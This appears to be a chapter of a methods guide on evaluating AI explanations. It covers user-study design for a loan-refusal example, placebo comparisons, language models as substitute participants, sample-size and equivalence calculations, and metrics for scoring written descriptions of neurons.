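### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

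Forward simulation would be too easy with the loan model if participants saw the contributions for the same application they had to predict. They could add the contributions to get 0.32, which is below the 0.50 needed for a loan, and predict a refusal. A counterfactual such as "with a higher income the loan would have been granted" would reveal the refusal without any arithmetic.

Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining some cases and testing participants on others. They also kept participants from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who knows the right answers can predict its output with 80% accuracy without understanding how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was right half the time, for both positive and negative answers. Someone who always predicted the right answer would then score only 50%. The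 researchers also required a prediction for every case, because otherwise an explanation that applied to only a few cases could have had an unfair advantage.

One study tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. In a forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. In a second test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its original decision.

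Only two methods raised accuracy significantly, and the evidence for both is fairly weak. LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by 11 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 20), and showing participants a similar training example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points (95% interval 1 to 18). Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so they could expect about one significant result by chance, and neither gain would pass a Bonferroni correction.

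They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But participants also saw the examples or inputs again and answered the same questions again, and no group repeated the task without explanations. Practice probably had little effect, because accuracy barely changed with several of the methods, but the design can't rule it out.

Later results have also been mixed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding. Researchers have also started to run simulation tests with language models in place of people. *ConSim* (2025) does this for explanations based on concepts, and describes the results as an approximation that can justify a human study but can't replace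 one.

### Comparison groups

The simplest comparison is with people who get no explanation, who should see the same cases the same number of times as everyone else. Even then, an improvement may not come from the explanation's content. People with an explanation have more to read and a reason to look at the application for longer, so they might notice the large debt by themselves.

A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing new, helps to separate these effects. For the loan, participants could read that the model compared the applicant's income, debt and other details with the average and that the resulting score was too low. They learn nothing about the model from this if they have already read it in the instructions. The placebo should be about as long as the real explanation and appear in the same place.

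In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a placebo in a study of US Social Security, the state pension. People can start claiming at different ages, and those who wait get larger monthly payments. The researchers recruited 189 people online and split them into three groups of 63. Participants tried to choose the claiming ages that a calculator had identified as best for invented people. They practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each answer.

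One group got nothing else. Another got placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The third got informative explanations, for example that this person would live a long time and should therefore wait for larger payments. Everyone then took a test of ten more scenarios without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
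|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

Errors fell by 0.36 years in the group that saw no explanations and by 0.43 years in the group that saw informative ones. If researchers had only compared people's errors before and after they saw informative explanations, they might have attributed the whole 0.43-year drop to the explanations.

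In the test, people who saw informative explanations did significantly better than the placebo group (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people who saw no explanation was smaller and not significant (p = 0.073), although they earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The placebo group therefore can't replace the group with no explanation. Comparing with a placebo shows whether the content of an explanation matters, but a lender also needs to know whether showing an explanation is better than showing none.

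The researchers wrote the informative explanations themselves, and each included a rule that participants could reuse. The study shows that a good explanation can teach people something that an empty one can't, but not that the output of an attribution method would do the same.

A random or false explanation can mislead people, so it isn't a placebo. In a study by Colin and colleagues, participants who saw maps calculated from the image alone, without using the model, predicted the model's output less accurately than participants who saw no map. An explanation that leads to more accurate predictions than such a map may therefore still be worse than no explanation.

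The study would also benefit from including another kind of help, such as similar past applications with the model's decisions. In most of the comparisons Müller reviewed, saliency maps did worse than other kinds of explanation, including similar examples. If applicants learn just as much from a few examples, the lender has little reason to give them attributions. The examples must not include a near copy of a test case, because it would reveal the answer.

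### What participants say and what they can do

After the test, Shymanski and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. People given placebo explanations made larger errors than people given informative ones, but were about as satisfied with the AI agent that delivered the explanations. Across the 126 people in those two groups, the correlation between satisfaction with the agent and test error was −0.07, with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.11. Someone who evaluated the explanations by satisfaction alone would have concluded that the placebo was just as good.

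Their other ratings were more closely related to performance. People who said the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), as did people who thought the practice had prepared them well (r = −0.39). This difference makes sense because two of the three statements about satisfaction with the agent were about enjoying it, and people can enjoy something without learning from it.

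However, these stronger correlations don't show that people could recognise a good explanation. Participants saw their errors after each test answer and filled in the survey at the end, so those who did well may have credited the explanations. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not differ significantly between the placebo and informative groups (p = 0.09), though a larger study might find a difference.

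Hase and Bansal asked participants whether each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". The ratings didn't clearly predict whether participants then answered correctly. For the personal records, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 percentage points, so there may be a small relationship. An explanation that combined several methods got an average rating of 5.1 out of 7 on these records but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. LIME, though, had both the highest rating and the largest improvement in accuracy.

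Ratings are still worth collecting because people may ignore a letter they find confusing or unpleasant. It is best to ask about usefulness and enjoyment separately, and before participants learn how well they did.

### Choosing and preparing participants

Participants in a study of loan-refusal letters should resemble the lender's applicants in age, education and experience with borrowing. A study with lay people can also answer general questions about how people read explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is which kinds are easiest to understand under severe time pressure. Such a study can't show whether an explanation would help a credit officer catch a bad decision, because credit officers know things about lending that lay people don't.

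There is little direct evidence on how much experts and lay people differ. Müller found only one study that examined expertise in the subject of the images. In that study, more experienced radiologists benefited from finer detail in saliency maps, while the choice of colours mattered more for less experienced ones. In another study, AI experts gained no more from saliency maps than lay people did when classifying everyday objects, so expertise in AI may not help much if the explanation doesn't suit the task.

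Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, asked five explainable-AI researchers and five lay people to rate written explanations from 1 to 5. Some of the explanations were captions from a program that described the picture without using the classifier's reasoning. When asked how much insight the texts gave into the classifier's decision, the experts gave the captions 1.74 and the paper's new method 3.40, while the lay people gave them 2.14 and 2.94. Both groups preferred the new method, the experts by a wider margin, but with only five people in each group, one or two unusual raters could have produced that difference between the groups.

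Training can make participants more consistent, but it can also make them less like ordinary readers. Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, first recruited online workers with an approval rate of at least 98% on at least 5,000 earlier tasks. The workers' ratings hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139. The researchers then hired graduate students, showed them examples of good, medium and bad explanations, and kept only those who got at least nine out of ten answers right on a test. Alpha rose to 0.721. The improvement may come partly from using graduate students and partly from teaching them what the researchers considered a good explanation. Such training is useful when participants must apply a fixed standard, but it would spoil a study of what applicants think of a letter.

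It is safer to train participants in the task without trying to influence their judgment. For example, they need to know that they should predict the model's decision, not their own. Researchers can check that they understand this with a few questions before the study starts.

The comprehension check should cover only the task, and the researcher should run it before assigning people to groups. Hase and Bansal tested whether participants understood both the procedure and their explanation method, and excluded two who scored badly. In a comparison of explanations, failure to understand an explanation is part of the result, and excluding the people who didn't understand it can hide its main weakness. If a third of readers can't follow a table of contributions and the researcher removes them, the table will look better than it is.

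The researcher should write down the other exclusion rules before collecting data. Reasonable rules cover duplicate accounts, unfinished sessions, failed attention checks and impossibly fast completion times, with the exact limits taken from a pilot. Setting the rules in advance prevents anyone from choosing, even unconsciously, the ones that make their explanation look best. The researcher should also report the result with everyone included, to show whether the exclusions made a difference.

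### Language models as substitute participants

Human participants are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Huang and colleagues paid $450 for human ratings of 300 explanations and $2 for ratings by GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Correlations between the human and GPT-3.5 ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. GPT-3.5 was better at separating good explanations from bad ones than at matching exact scores on a seven-point scale. But people had written all the explanations in this test, and the human raters had learned the researchers' standards, so the result is weak evidence of how lay readers would rate a model's explanations.

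In a much broader test, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*) adapted five user studies for 14 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and checked whether the models' answers led to the same conclusions as the original participants'. The average rank correlation was 0.65. In the study closest to forward simulation, people had learned to predict the output of a formula for blood alcohol. They were correct 63.6% of the time with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. The three conditions came out in the same order for eight of the 14 models.

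This result is encouraging, but three things weaken the evidence. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly and an even chance of a correlation of at least 0.5. The confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human ranking, although some of the differences in the human results were small. The 14 models also probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

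One of the five studies was about loans. Kenny and colleagues asked the models how willing they would be to follow 200 plans for getting a rejected application approved. They measured how strongly willingness fell as the required changes got larger, and found correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. In the original study, this pattern was only moderate in people. A high score therefore means that a model's willingness falls strongly as the changes get larger, and a model that showed this pattern more strongly than people do would score higher than one that matched them.

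Language models also have abilities that lay participants lack. Kenny and colleagues left one text classification task out of their main results because the models were already so accurate without help that explanations could add little. Something similar could happen with the loan model. In the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw eight accurate weights predicted the model's outputs less accurately than people who saw none. A language model can easily multiply and add eight numbers, so testing with one might not reveal this problem.

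Answers can also depend on how the researcher sets up the simulation. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) lists the model's persona, the wording, the order of the options and the answer format among the things that change simulated behaviour. In healthcare, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models resembled people at some stages of a moral judgment but systematically differed on the decisions with consequences. Collecting more responses from a model doesn't remove such differences. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses usually gave the same ranking as the model's full data, but a stable ranking can still differ from people's.

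Language models are more useful for preparing a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to find survey questions that different groups might interpret differently, so that researchers can rewrite them before recruiting anyone. Kenny and colleagues suggest using models to shortlist explanations for a human pilot, but don't expect models to replace user studies. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe collecting some human answers and using them to statistically correct the simulated ones. Under explicit assumptions, this can give more precise estimates than spending the same money on human participants alone, but it still requires human data from the study in question.

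### A complete design for the loan letter

The lender wants to know whether a table of the six contributions helps refused applicants see what would change the decision. Because the model is linear, the lender can first check that the numbers in the table are right. If they are right and the table still doesn't help, the problem is how people read it.

**Participants and training.** The lender recruits adults who have applied for credit or might do so, and pays a bonus for each correct answer. Participants learn which six facts the model receives and that it grants loans at scores of 0.50 or higher. They practise on an invented model that selects tenants, which teaches them the format without revealing anything about the loan model. They then answer three questions to show that they understand the task. Anyone who fails gets a second attempt, and only those who pass continue.

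**Groups.** A computer then assigns each person at random to one of four groups: no explanation, the placebo, three similar past applications with the model's decisions, or the table of contributions. Each person stays in one group, because someone who had seen the table could use what they learned from it in another group. All groups see the applicant's details, the average applicant's details and the score. If only the group with the table saw the score, the lender couldn't tell whether the score or the contributions had helped.

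**Task.** Everyone sees the same 16 refusals in random order, each with one proposed change, and says whether the model would now grant the loan. The explanation of the original refusal stays on the screen, as a letter would stay on an applicant's table. For the applicant in the running example, possible changes include:

| Proposed change | New score | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls to the average | 0.62 | Grant |
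| Income rises by $10,000 | 0.52 | Grant |
| Income rises by $5,000 | 0.42 | Refuse |
| Postcode changes to an average one | 0.30 | Refuse |

Half of the 16 changes lead to a loan. The lender also runs a pilot in which people guess without help. It uses the results to choose changes so that common sense is right for half of those that lead to a loan and half of those that don't. Someone who relies on common sense will then get about eight answers right. Participants don't find out whether they were right until the end.

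After the last refusal and before seeing their results, participants rate how well they could tell what would change the decision. They separately rate how satisfied they were with the information.

**Analysis.** The main outcome is the number of correct answers. Before the study, the lender writes down that it will compare the table with no explanation and with the placebo. It also records its exclusion rules and a sample size based on the smallest improvement that would justify changing the letter. It reports accuracy separately for changes that lead to a loan and changes that don't, because a table that only made people more optimistic would raise accuracy on the first and lower it on the second.

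If the table beats both the placebo and no explanation, the lender has good reason to add it to the letter. If it beats no explanation but does no better than the placebo, the benefit may come from the extra attention, and a simpler letter might work as well. If it beats only the placebo, the placebo may have distracted people, and the lender has no evidence that the table is better than nothing. If the similar applications help more than the table, the lender should consider sending those instead, after checking that they don't reveal other customers' details.

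## How many participants and questions a user study needs

The lender has to decide how small an improvement would still justify changing its letter, because smaller differences take more data to detect. Suppose that people without an explanation predict 70% of the model's decisions correctly, and that the lender wants to detect a rise to 80%. With a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power, each group needs

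n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers, where p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.80 and p̄ is their average. That comes to 294 per group if all the answers are independent. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take 1,251, and a rise of 20 points would take 62.

Medical researchers sometimes choose the smallest difference that patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain patients, who start to feel "slightly better" when their pain rating drops by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A lender has no such figure and would have to weigh the cost of a new letter against the number of applicants it would help.

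Planning a study around the difference that an earlier study found is risky. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for running user studies of explanations, used its own results to calculate that a new study would need 154 participants for a dataset of loan applications and 22,395 for a dataset called RCDV. *OpenHEXAI* attributes the gap to noisier results on RCDV, but for noise alone to explain it, the variance would have to be 145 times as large. More likely, the six conditions had almost the same accuracy on RCDV, so a researcher who recruited 22,395 people would be looking for a difference too small to matter.

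### Several answers from each person

If every participant answers 20 questions, 15 participants seem to be enough to provide 294 answers. But some people are better at the task than others, so one person's answers tend to be similar and don't count as 20 independent cases. Researchers have the same problem when they assign whole classes or clinics to a treatment. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, which multiplies the required number by the design effect:

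design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of answers per person, and the ICC (intracluster correlation) is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With 20 questions and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Each group then needs about 853 answers, or 43 participants.

| Questions per person | Participants per group, ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
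| 1 | 294 | 294 | 294 |
| 10 | 43 | 56 | 83 |
| 20 | 29 | 43 | 71 |
| 40 | 22 | 36 | 65 |
| No limit | 15 | 30 | 59 |

Going from 20 questions to 40 doubles each participant's work but reduces the number of participants needed by only seven per group when the ICC is 0.1. That ICC means people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. With 20 questions, these real differences between people already account for about 69% of the variance in their scores. More questions measure each person's accuracy more precisely, which can reduce only the other 31%.

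*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same limit for medical trials. If the number of clinics is fixed, a trial cannot detect some differences, however many patients each clinic enrols. In the loan study, with 25 people per group and an ICC of 0.1, adding questions would never give the study 80% power to detect a 10-point improvement.

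The ICC is hard to guess, so it is better to estimate it from a pilot. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values lie between 0 and 0.20, but those are correlations between different students in the same group, and one person's answers could be more alike than that.

The loan-letter study in the previous section needs more than 43 people per group. Participants can get only half of its 16 questions right using common sense. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes 388 independent answers per group, or 61 participants per group at an ICC of 0.1. If the lender tests each of its two planned comparisons at a significance level of 2.5% instead of 5%, the study needs 74 participants per group, or 296 in total across the four groups.

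A user study should recruit extra people to replace those it excludes. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study of how people rely on AI advice, needed 230 participants and recruited 324. Ninety failed an attention check, which left 234.

### The questions are also a sample

The lender wants to know whether the table helps with refusals in general, not just with the 16 or 20 in the test. Some questions are harder than others, but this mostly cancels out because every group answers the same ones. A bigger problem is that the table may help more with some questions than with others.

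For example, the table might raise accuracy by 30 points on half of all possible questions and lower it by 10 on the other half, an average gain of 10. A random set of 20 questions could easily contain more of one kind than the other. With 43 participants per group, the power to detect the average gain over all possible questions would be about 42%. Doubling the number of participants would raise it to about 50%, and doubling the number of questions to about 60%. With 20 questions, even unlimited participants would raise it to only about 61%.

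So extra questions can be valuable, but only if they are new and cover more of the situations applicants face. If the researcher knows in advance which kinds of question matter, including a fixed number of each also helps, as in the loan study.

A mixed-effects model can account for the sampling of both participants and questions. For the loan study, it would predict whether an answer is correct from the participant's group, the participant's general ability, the question's difficulty, and how much the explanation helps with that question. It treats the last three as random draws from larger populations of people and questions. If the model left out how much the explanation's benefit varies between questions, the results would look more certain than they are. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used a mixed-effects model to analyse how accurately people understood explanations.

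Some researchers instead run one analysis on the averages for each person and another on the averages for each question. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a brain-imaging paper, warns that this doesn't keep the false positive rate at its intended level.

To plan a study with a mixed-effects model, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* recommends an online calculator by Westfall and colleagues. The researcher enters the expected effect and the share of the variance that comes from each source. In the paper's worked example, differences between participants account for 29% of the variance and differences between items for 6%. Variation in the effect from participant to participant accounts for less than 0.1%, as does variation from item to item. The effect could vary much more in a study of explanations, since Colin and colleagues found that saliency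 maps helped people with leaves but not with foxes. A pilot with three or four questions couldn't estimate this variation.

### Comparing people with each other or with themselves

Each participant sees only one kind of explanation in a between-subject design and every kind in a within-subject design. Rong and colleagues found that just over 55% of the user studies in their survey were between-subject and around 30% were within-subject, while the rest combined the two.

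A within-subject design needs fewer participants because it compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability cancel out. Suppose every participant answers ten loan questions with the table and ten without it. If the table helps everyone equally, about 27 participants are enough to detect a rise from 70% to 80%, compared with 86 in two separate groups. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 44 are needed. Half the participants should see each question with the table and half without it, so that the questions are equally difficult in both conditions.

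This is why researchers often use within-subject designs when suitable participants are scarce. Rong and colleagues cite one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists.

Some experimental psychologists go further and use fewer participants, giving each one more trials. *How Many Participants?* describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which 20 people with 10 trials each, or 8 people with 50 trials each, gave enough power to detect a large effect on attention. *Power Contours* discusses conditions under which this works well, such as when the effect is in the same direction for everyone. But most of its example datasets repeat identical stimuli, often simple patterns. In a study of explanations, people would remember a loan application after seeing it once, and an explanation may help some of them and confuse others.

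Carry-over from one condition to the next is a more serious problem, so each person in the loan-letter study stays in one group. Suppose the table raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and people who see it first still get 76% right after it is taken away. The measured gain would be 10 points among people who see the table second but only 4 among those who see it first. The average gain would be 7 points, which would take about twice as many people to detect as a gain of 10.

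Randomising the order balances practice and fatigue, but it doesn't remove this kind of carry-over. The researcher could analyse only the first half of the session, before anyone has switched, but that would leave a between-subject study with too few people. The researcher could also use two unrelated models, such as one for loans and one for selecting tenants, and explain only one of them to each participant. What people learn about one model would then be less useful for predicting the other.

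A between-subject study can get some of the same benefit from a pre-test. If all participants first answer ten questions without an explanation, the analysis can adjust for how well they did. At an ICC of 0.1, this reduces the number of participants needed for the 20-question test from 43 per group to about 28. The pre-test takes time, but explanations can't influence the answers to it because participants haven't seen any yet.

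### Reporting that an explanation made no difference

A non-significant result can mean that an explanation has no useful effect or that the study was too small to find one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) points out that researchers often wrongly treat such a result as evidence of no effect.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 10 percentage points in either direction, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a benefit or a harm of at least that size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can treat the two conditions as practically equivalent. Running both tests is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

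In the loan study with 20 questions and an ICC of 0.1, possible results include:

| Participants per group | Observed gain (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1 | −6 to 8 | −5 to 7 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 43 | 5 | −2 to 12 | −1 to 11 | Inconclusive |
| 43 | 8 | 1 to 15 | 2 to 14 | The table helps, but perhaps by less than 10 points |
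| 1,000 | 2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.8 to 3.2 | The table helps, but too little to matter |

If the table truly makes no difference, a study with about 47 participants per group has an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a 10-point margin. A 5-point margin requires about 187 per group.

Researchers need to choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any result looks equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) acknowledges that it did not do this. The researchers had planned to base the sample size on the effects in a pilot, but those were close to zero and would have required an unrealistic number of people. They later tested whether telling people that a partner was an AI changed how many tokens they contributed to a group, using a margin of 5 tokens, or 5% of what each person started with. The 90% interval ruled out effects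 larger than about 4 tokens. The margin is reasonable, but the result would be more convincing if the researchers had registered the margin in advance.

Calculating a study's power afterward from the effect it found doesn't help. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that power calculated this way depends only on the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a power of 50%, regardless of the number of participants. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects the study can't rule out.

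If the number of participants is fixed, the researcher can instead calculate the smallest effect the study is likely to detect. *Bloom* (2025), which tested an app that uses a language model to help people change their behaviour, did this for its 54 participants. The study could detect moderate improvements within each person, but not small or moderate differences between the app's two versions. For a simple comparison of two groups of 27, 80% power requires a difference of nearly 0.8 standard deviations.

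### How researchers justify their samples

Few researchers explain how they chose their sample size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. It counted any reason given before data collection as a justification, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies, but 194 of the papers (88%) gave none. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Only 11 of the 220 papers described their research as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the omission.

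Peters and Carman also checked how far the papers generalised. Of the papers, 150 (68%) drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 127 of those had not justified their sample size. Of the 152 studies that tested only lay users, 107 did not report asking about participants' technical background, so some of those participants may have known a lot about machine learning.

The 68% figure depends on a strict standard. One broad sentence was enough for a paper to count toward it, even if the rest was careful, and some of the examples would have passed if they had said that users "preferred" an explanation rather than "prefer" it. Changing the tense doesn't make a sample more representative, and few readers would notice the difference.

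Peters and Carman also treat one of their null results as stronger evidence than it is. Among the quantitative studies, they found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples (p = 0.061), which they take to suggest that many of the conclusions lacked support. But the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.01 to 0.34, so there could well be a modest link. The link was significant (p = 0.027) when they excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review. Their main finding about missing justifications doesn't depend on this result, and a larger sample from an unusual group of people wouldn't justify a broad conclusion.

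Typical sample sizes vary greatly with the kind of study. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at Peters and Carman's data and found that the eight qualitative studies that included lay users had a median of 11 participants. Small samples are normal for long interviews, which aim to discover how people think rather than estimate an average.

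Small samples are harder to defend in quantitative studies. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, and only six of them recognised the sample size as a limitation. The 121 studies in a broader review, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), averaged 95 participants, but 81 had fewer than 100. Sample sizes alone don't show whether researchers now justify them more often.

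Some recent studies report a power analysis, but often with a conventional effect size instead of the smallest one that matters. *Explanation Navigator* and *To Err Is AI!* both used *f* = 0.25, which researchers call a medium effect. *f* is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For two groups of equal size, 0.25 means a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 8 percentage points in the 20-question loan test. That is close to the lender's 10 points, but in another study the conventional value could be far too large or too small.

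### Checking a published power analysis

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of saliency map, showing each to a separate group of graduates in information or communication technology. They planned to detect an effect of *f* = 0.175 with 80% power at the 5% significance level. They report basing the calculation on a one-way ANOVA, which tests whether several group averages differ, and getting a sample size of 174 participants.

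The standard calculation for a one-way ANOVA with three groups gives 318 participants, or 106 per group. The required total is roughly 9.7/*f*², where *f* is the effect size. For *f* = 0.19, the calculation gives 270 participants, which matches the number in *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?* (2025), a study of conversations between people and artificial agents. For *f* = 0.25, it gives 159, or 53 per group, as *Explanation Navigator* reports.

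Kares and colleagues may have used a different setting in their software, G\*Power. Each participant completed 12 trials. If the correlation between one person's trials is 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the 12 trials provide as much information as about 1.85 independent ones. Entering 12 measurements and a correlation of 0.5 gives exactly 174 participants. The paper doesn't say that they entered these values, but the exact match suggests they did.

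If so, the plan could be right for the prediction tasks, which participants repeated in every trial, but it would be wrong for trust and satisfaction, because participants rated those only once, at the end. With the 166 people analyzed, a one-way ANOVA has only about 50% power to detect *f* = 0.175, and reaches 80% power only when *f* is about 0.24.

This matters because Kares and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or satisfaction and summarise this as "no difference". The study was designed to detect an *f* of 0.175, which could mean, for example, that one kind of map scores 0.37 standard deviations above or below the other two. Judging by the width of the intervals, that is roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point satisfaction scale. The estimated difference in satisfaction between two of the maps, LIME and Grad-CAM, was −0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33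 to 0.11, so the study can't rule out a difference of the size it was designed to detect.

The results still rule out large differences. The intervals comparing Grad-CAM with the other two maps on trust and satisfaction all lie within half a point of zero. If Kares and colleagues had chosen half a point as their margin in advance, they could have called those ratings equivalent. With a margin of 0.2 points, none of the comparisons would have passed. To have an 80% chance of showing that satisfaction was equivalent within 0.2 points, they would have needed roughly 160 people per group, about three times as many as they had.

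## Testing written descriptions of neurons and of model behaviour

A written description has no numbers to correlate with a reference, so an evaluator first has to turn it into predictions. Researchers do this most often for neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. A neuron produces one number for every input, its activation, and it "fires" when that number is high. The description "fires on dogs" predicts high activations for pictures of dogs and low ones for everything else. The evaluator compares these predictions with the neuron's recorded activations, which are the reference for when it fires. Finding out what the neuron contributes to the model's output takes different tests.

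In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated this for language models. A second language model read a neuron's description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and recorded activations.

Newer evaluations follow the same steps. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that almost all of them compare two lists: the neuron's activations and a record of how well each input fits the description. The second list can come from paid raters, existing labels or another model. The paper's framework, NeuronEval, covers 19 earlier methods. These used many different metrics to compare the lists, often without a stated reason, although the choice of metric matters a great deal.

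### Animals, dogs and poodles

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pictures out of 10,000, and those are all the pictures of dogs. Four descriptions of it would score as follows:

| Description | Pictures it fits | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things | All 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Undefined |
| Animals | 1,000, including all 100 dogs | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
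| Dogs | The 100 dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Poodles | 20 of the dogs | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Recall is the share of the pictures that fire the neuron that also fit the description. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the description that fire the neuron. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For two yes-or-no lists, Pearson's r becomes

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

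where *a* counts the pictures that fire the neuron and fit the description, *b* those that only fire it, *c* those that only fit, and *d* those that do neither. For "animals", these are 100, 0, 900 and 9,000.

Making a description vaguer never lowers its recall, because the vaguer phrase still fits every picture that the old one did. "Animals" and even "things" therefore get the same recall as the correct answer. Precision has the opposite problem, because a description that is too narrow, such as "poodles", can still get a perfect score.

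This matters because the usual test with human raters measures only recall. Researchers show raters the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. For the dog neuron, raters would see about 20 dogs and agree that these are animals, but they would never see the 900 other animals that didn't activate the neuron.

F1 and correlation both rank "dogs" first and "poodles" above "animals". But "animals" is more useful than "poodles" for finding all the pictures that might activate the neuron, because "poodles" would miss 80 of them.

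### Two tests for 18 metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 metrics by damaging a correct set of labels and checking whether the score fell. Their missing-labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. Their extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. On the dog neuron, the typical results would be:

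| Labels | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 of the dogs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 99.5% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 100 dogs and 100 other pictures | 1.0 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers used real neurons from image and language models, and simulated neurons that fired at different rates.

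Five metrics passed: Pearson's r, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. Eleven failed and two were borderline. Recall did not decrease for any neuron in the extra-labels test, and precision decreased for only 46% of real neurons in the missing-labels test.

Most failures happened because neurons fire rarely. For the dog neuron, a description that fits none of the pictures, such as "submarines", has an accuracy of 99%, compared with 91% for "animals". If a neuron fires on one picture in 2,000, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by 0.0005, which is too little for accuracy to pass the test. Spearman's rho failed both tests because most inputs barely activate the neuron and their order largely determines the score, as with the irrelevant words in a long review.

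The tests are easy by design. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing them as necessary but not sufficient, because the tests check only whether a score falls, not whether it falls by a sensible amount. Random extra labels also differ from the errors in real descriptions, but the results were essentially the same with real broader categories instead.

The researchers also tested the metrics on neurons whose function is known. For example, each output neuron of an image classifier is trained to fire for one class, so its correct description should be the name of that class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the wrong ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every wrong one, and guessing gives a result close to 0.

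| Metric | Result on known neurons | Missing- and extra-labels tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.88 | Passed |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | Passed |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 | Passed |
| F1 or intersection over union | 0.81 | Passed |
| Precision | 0.80 | Failed missing labels |
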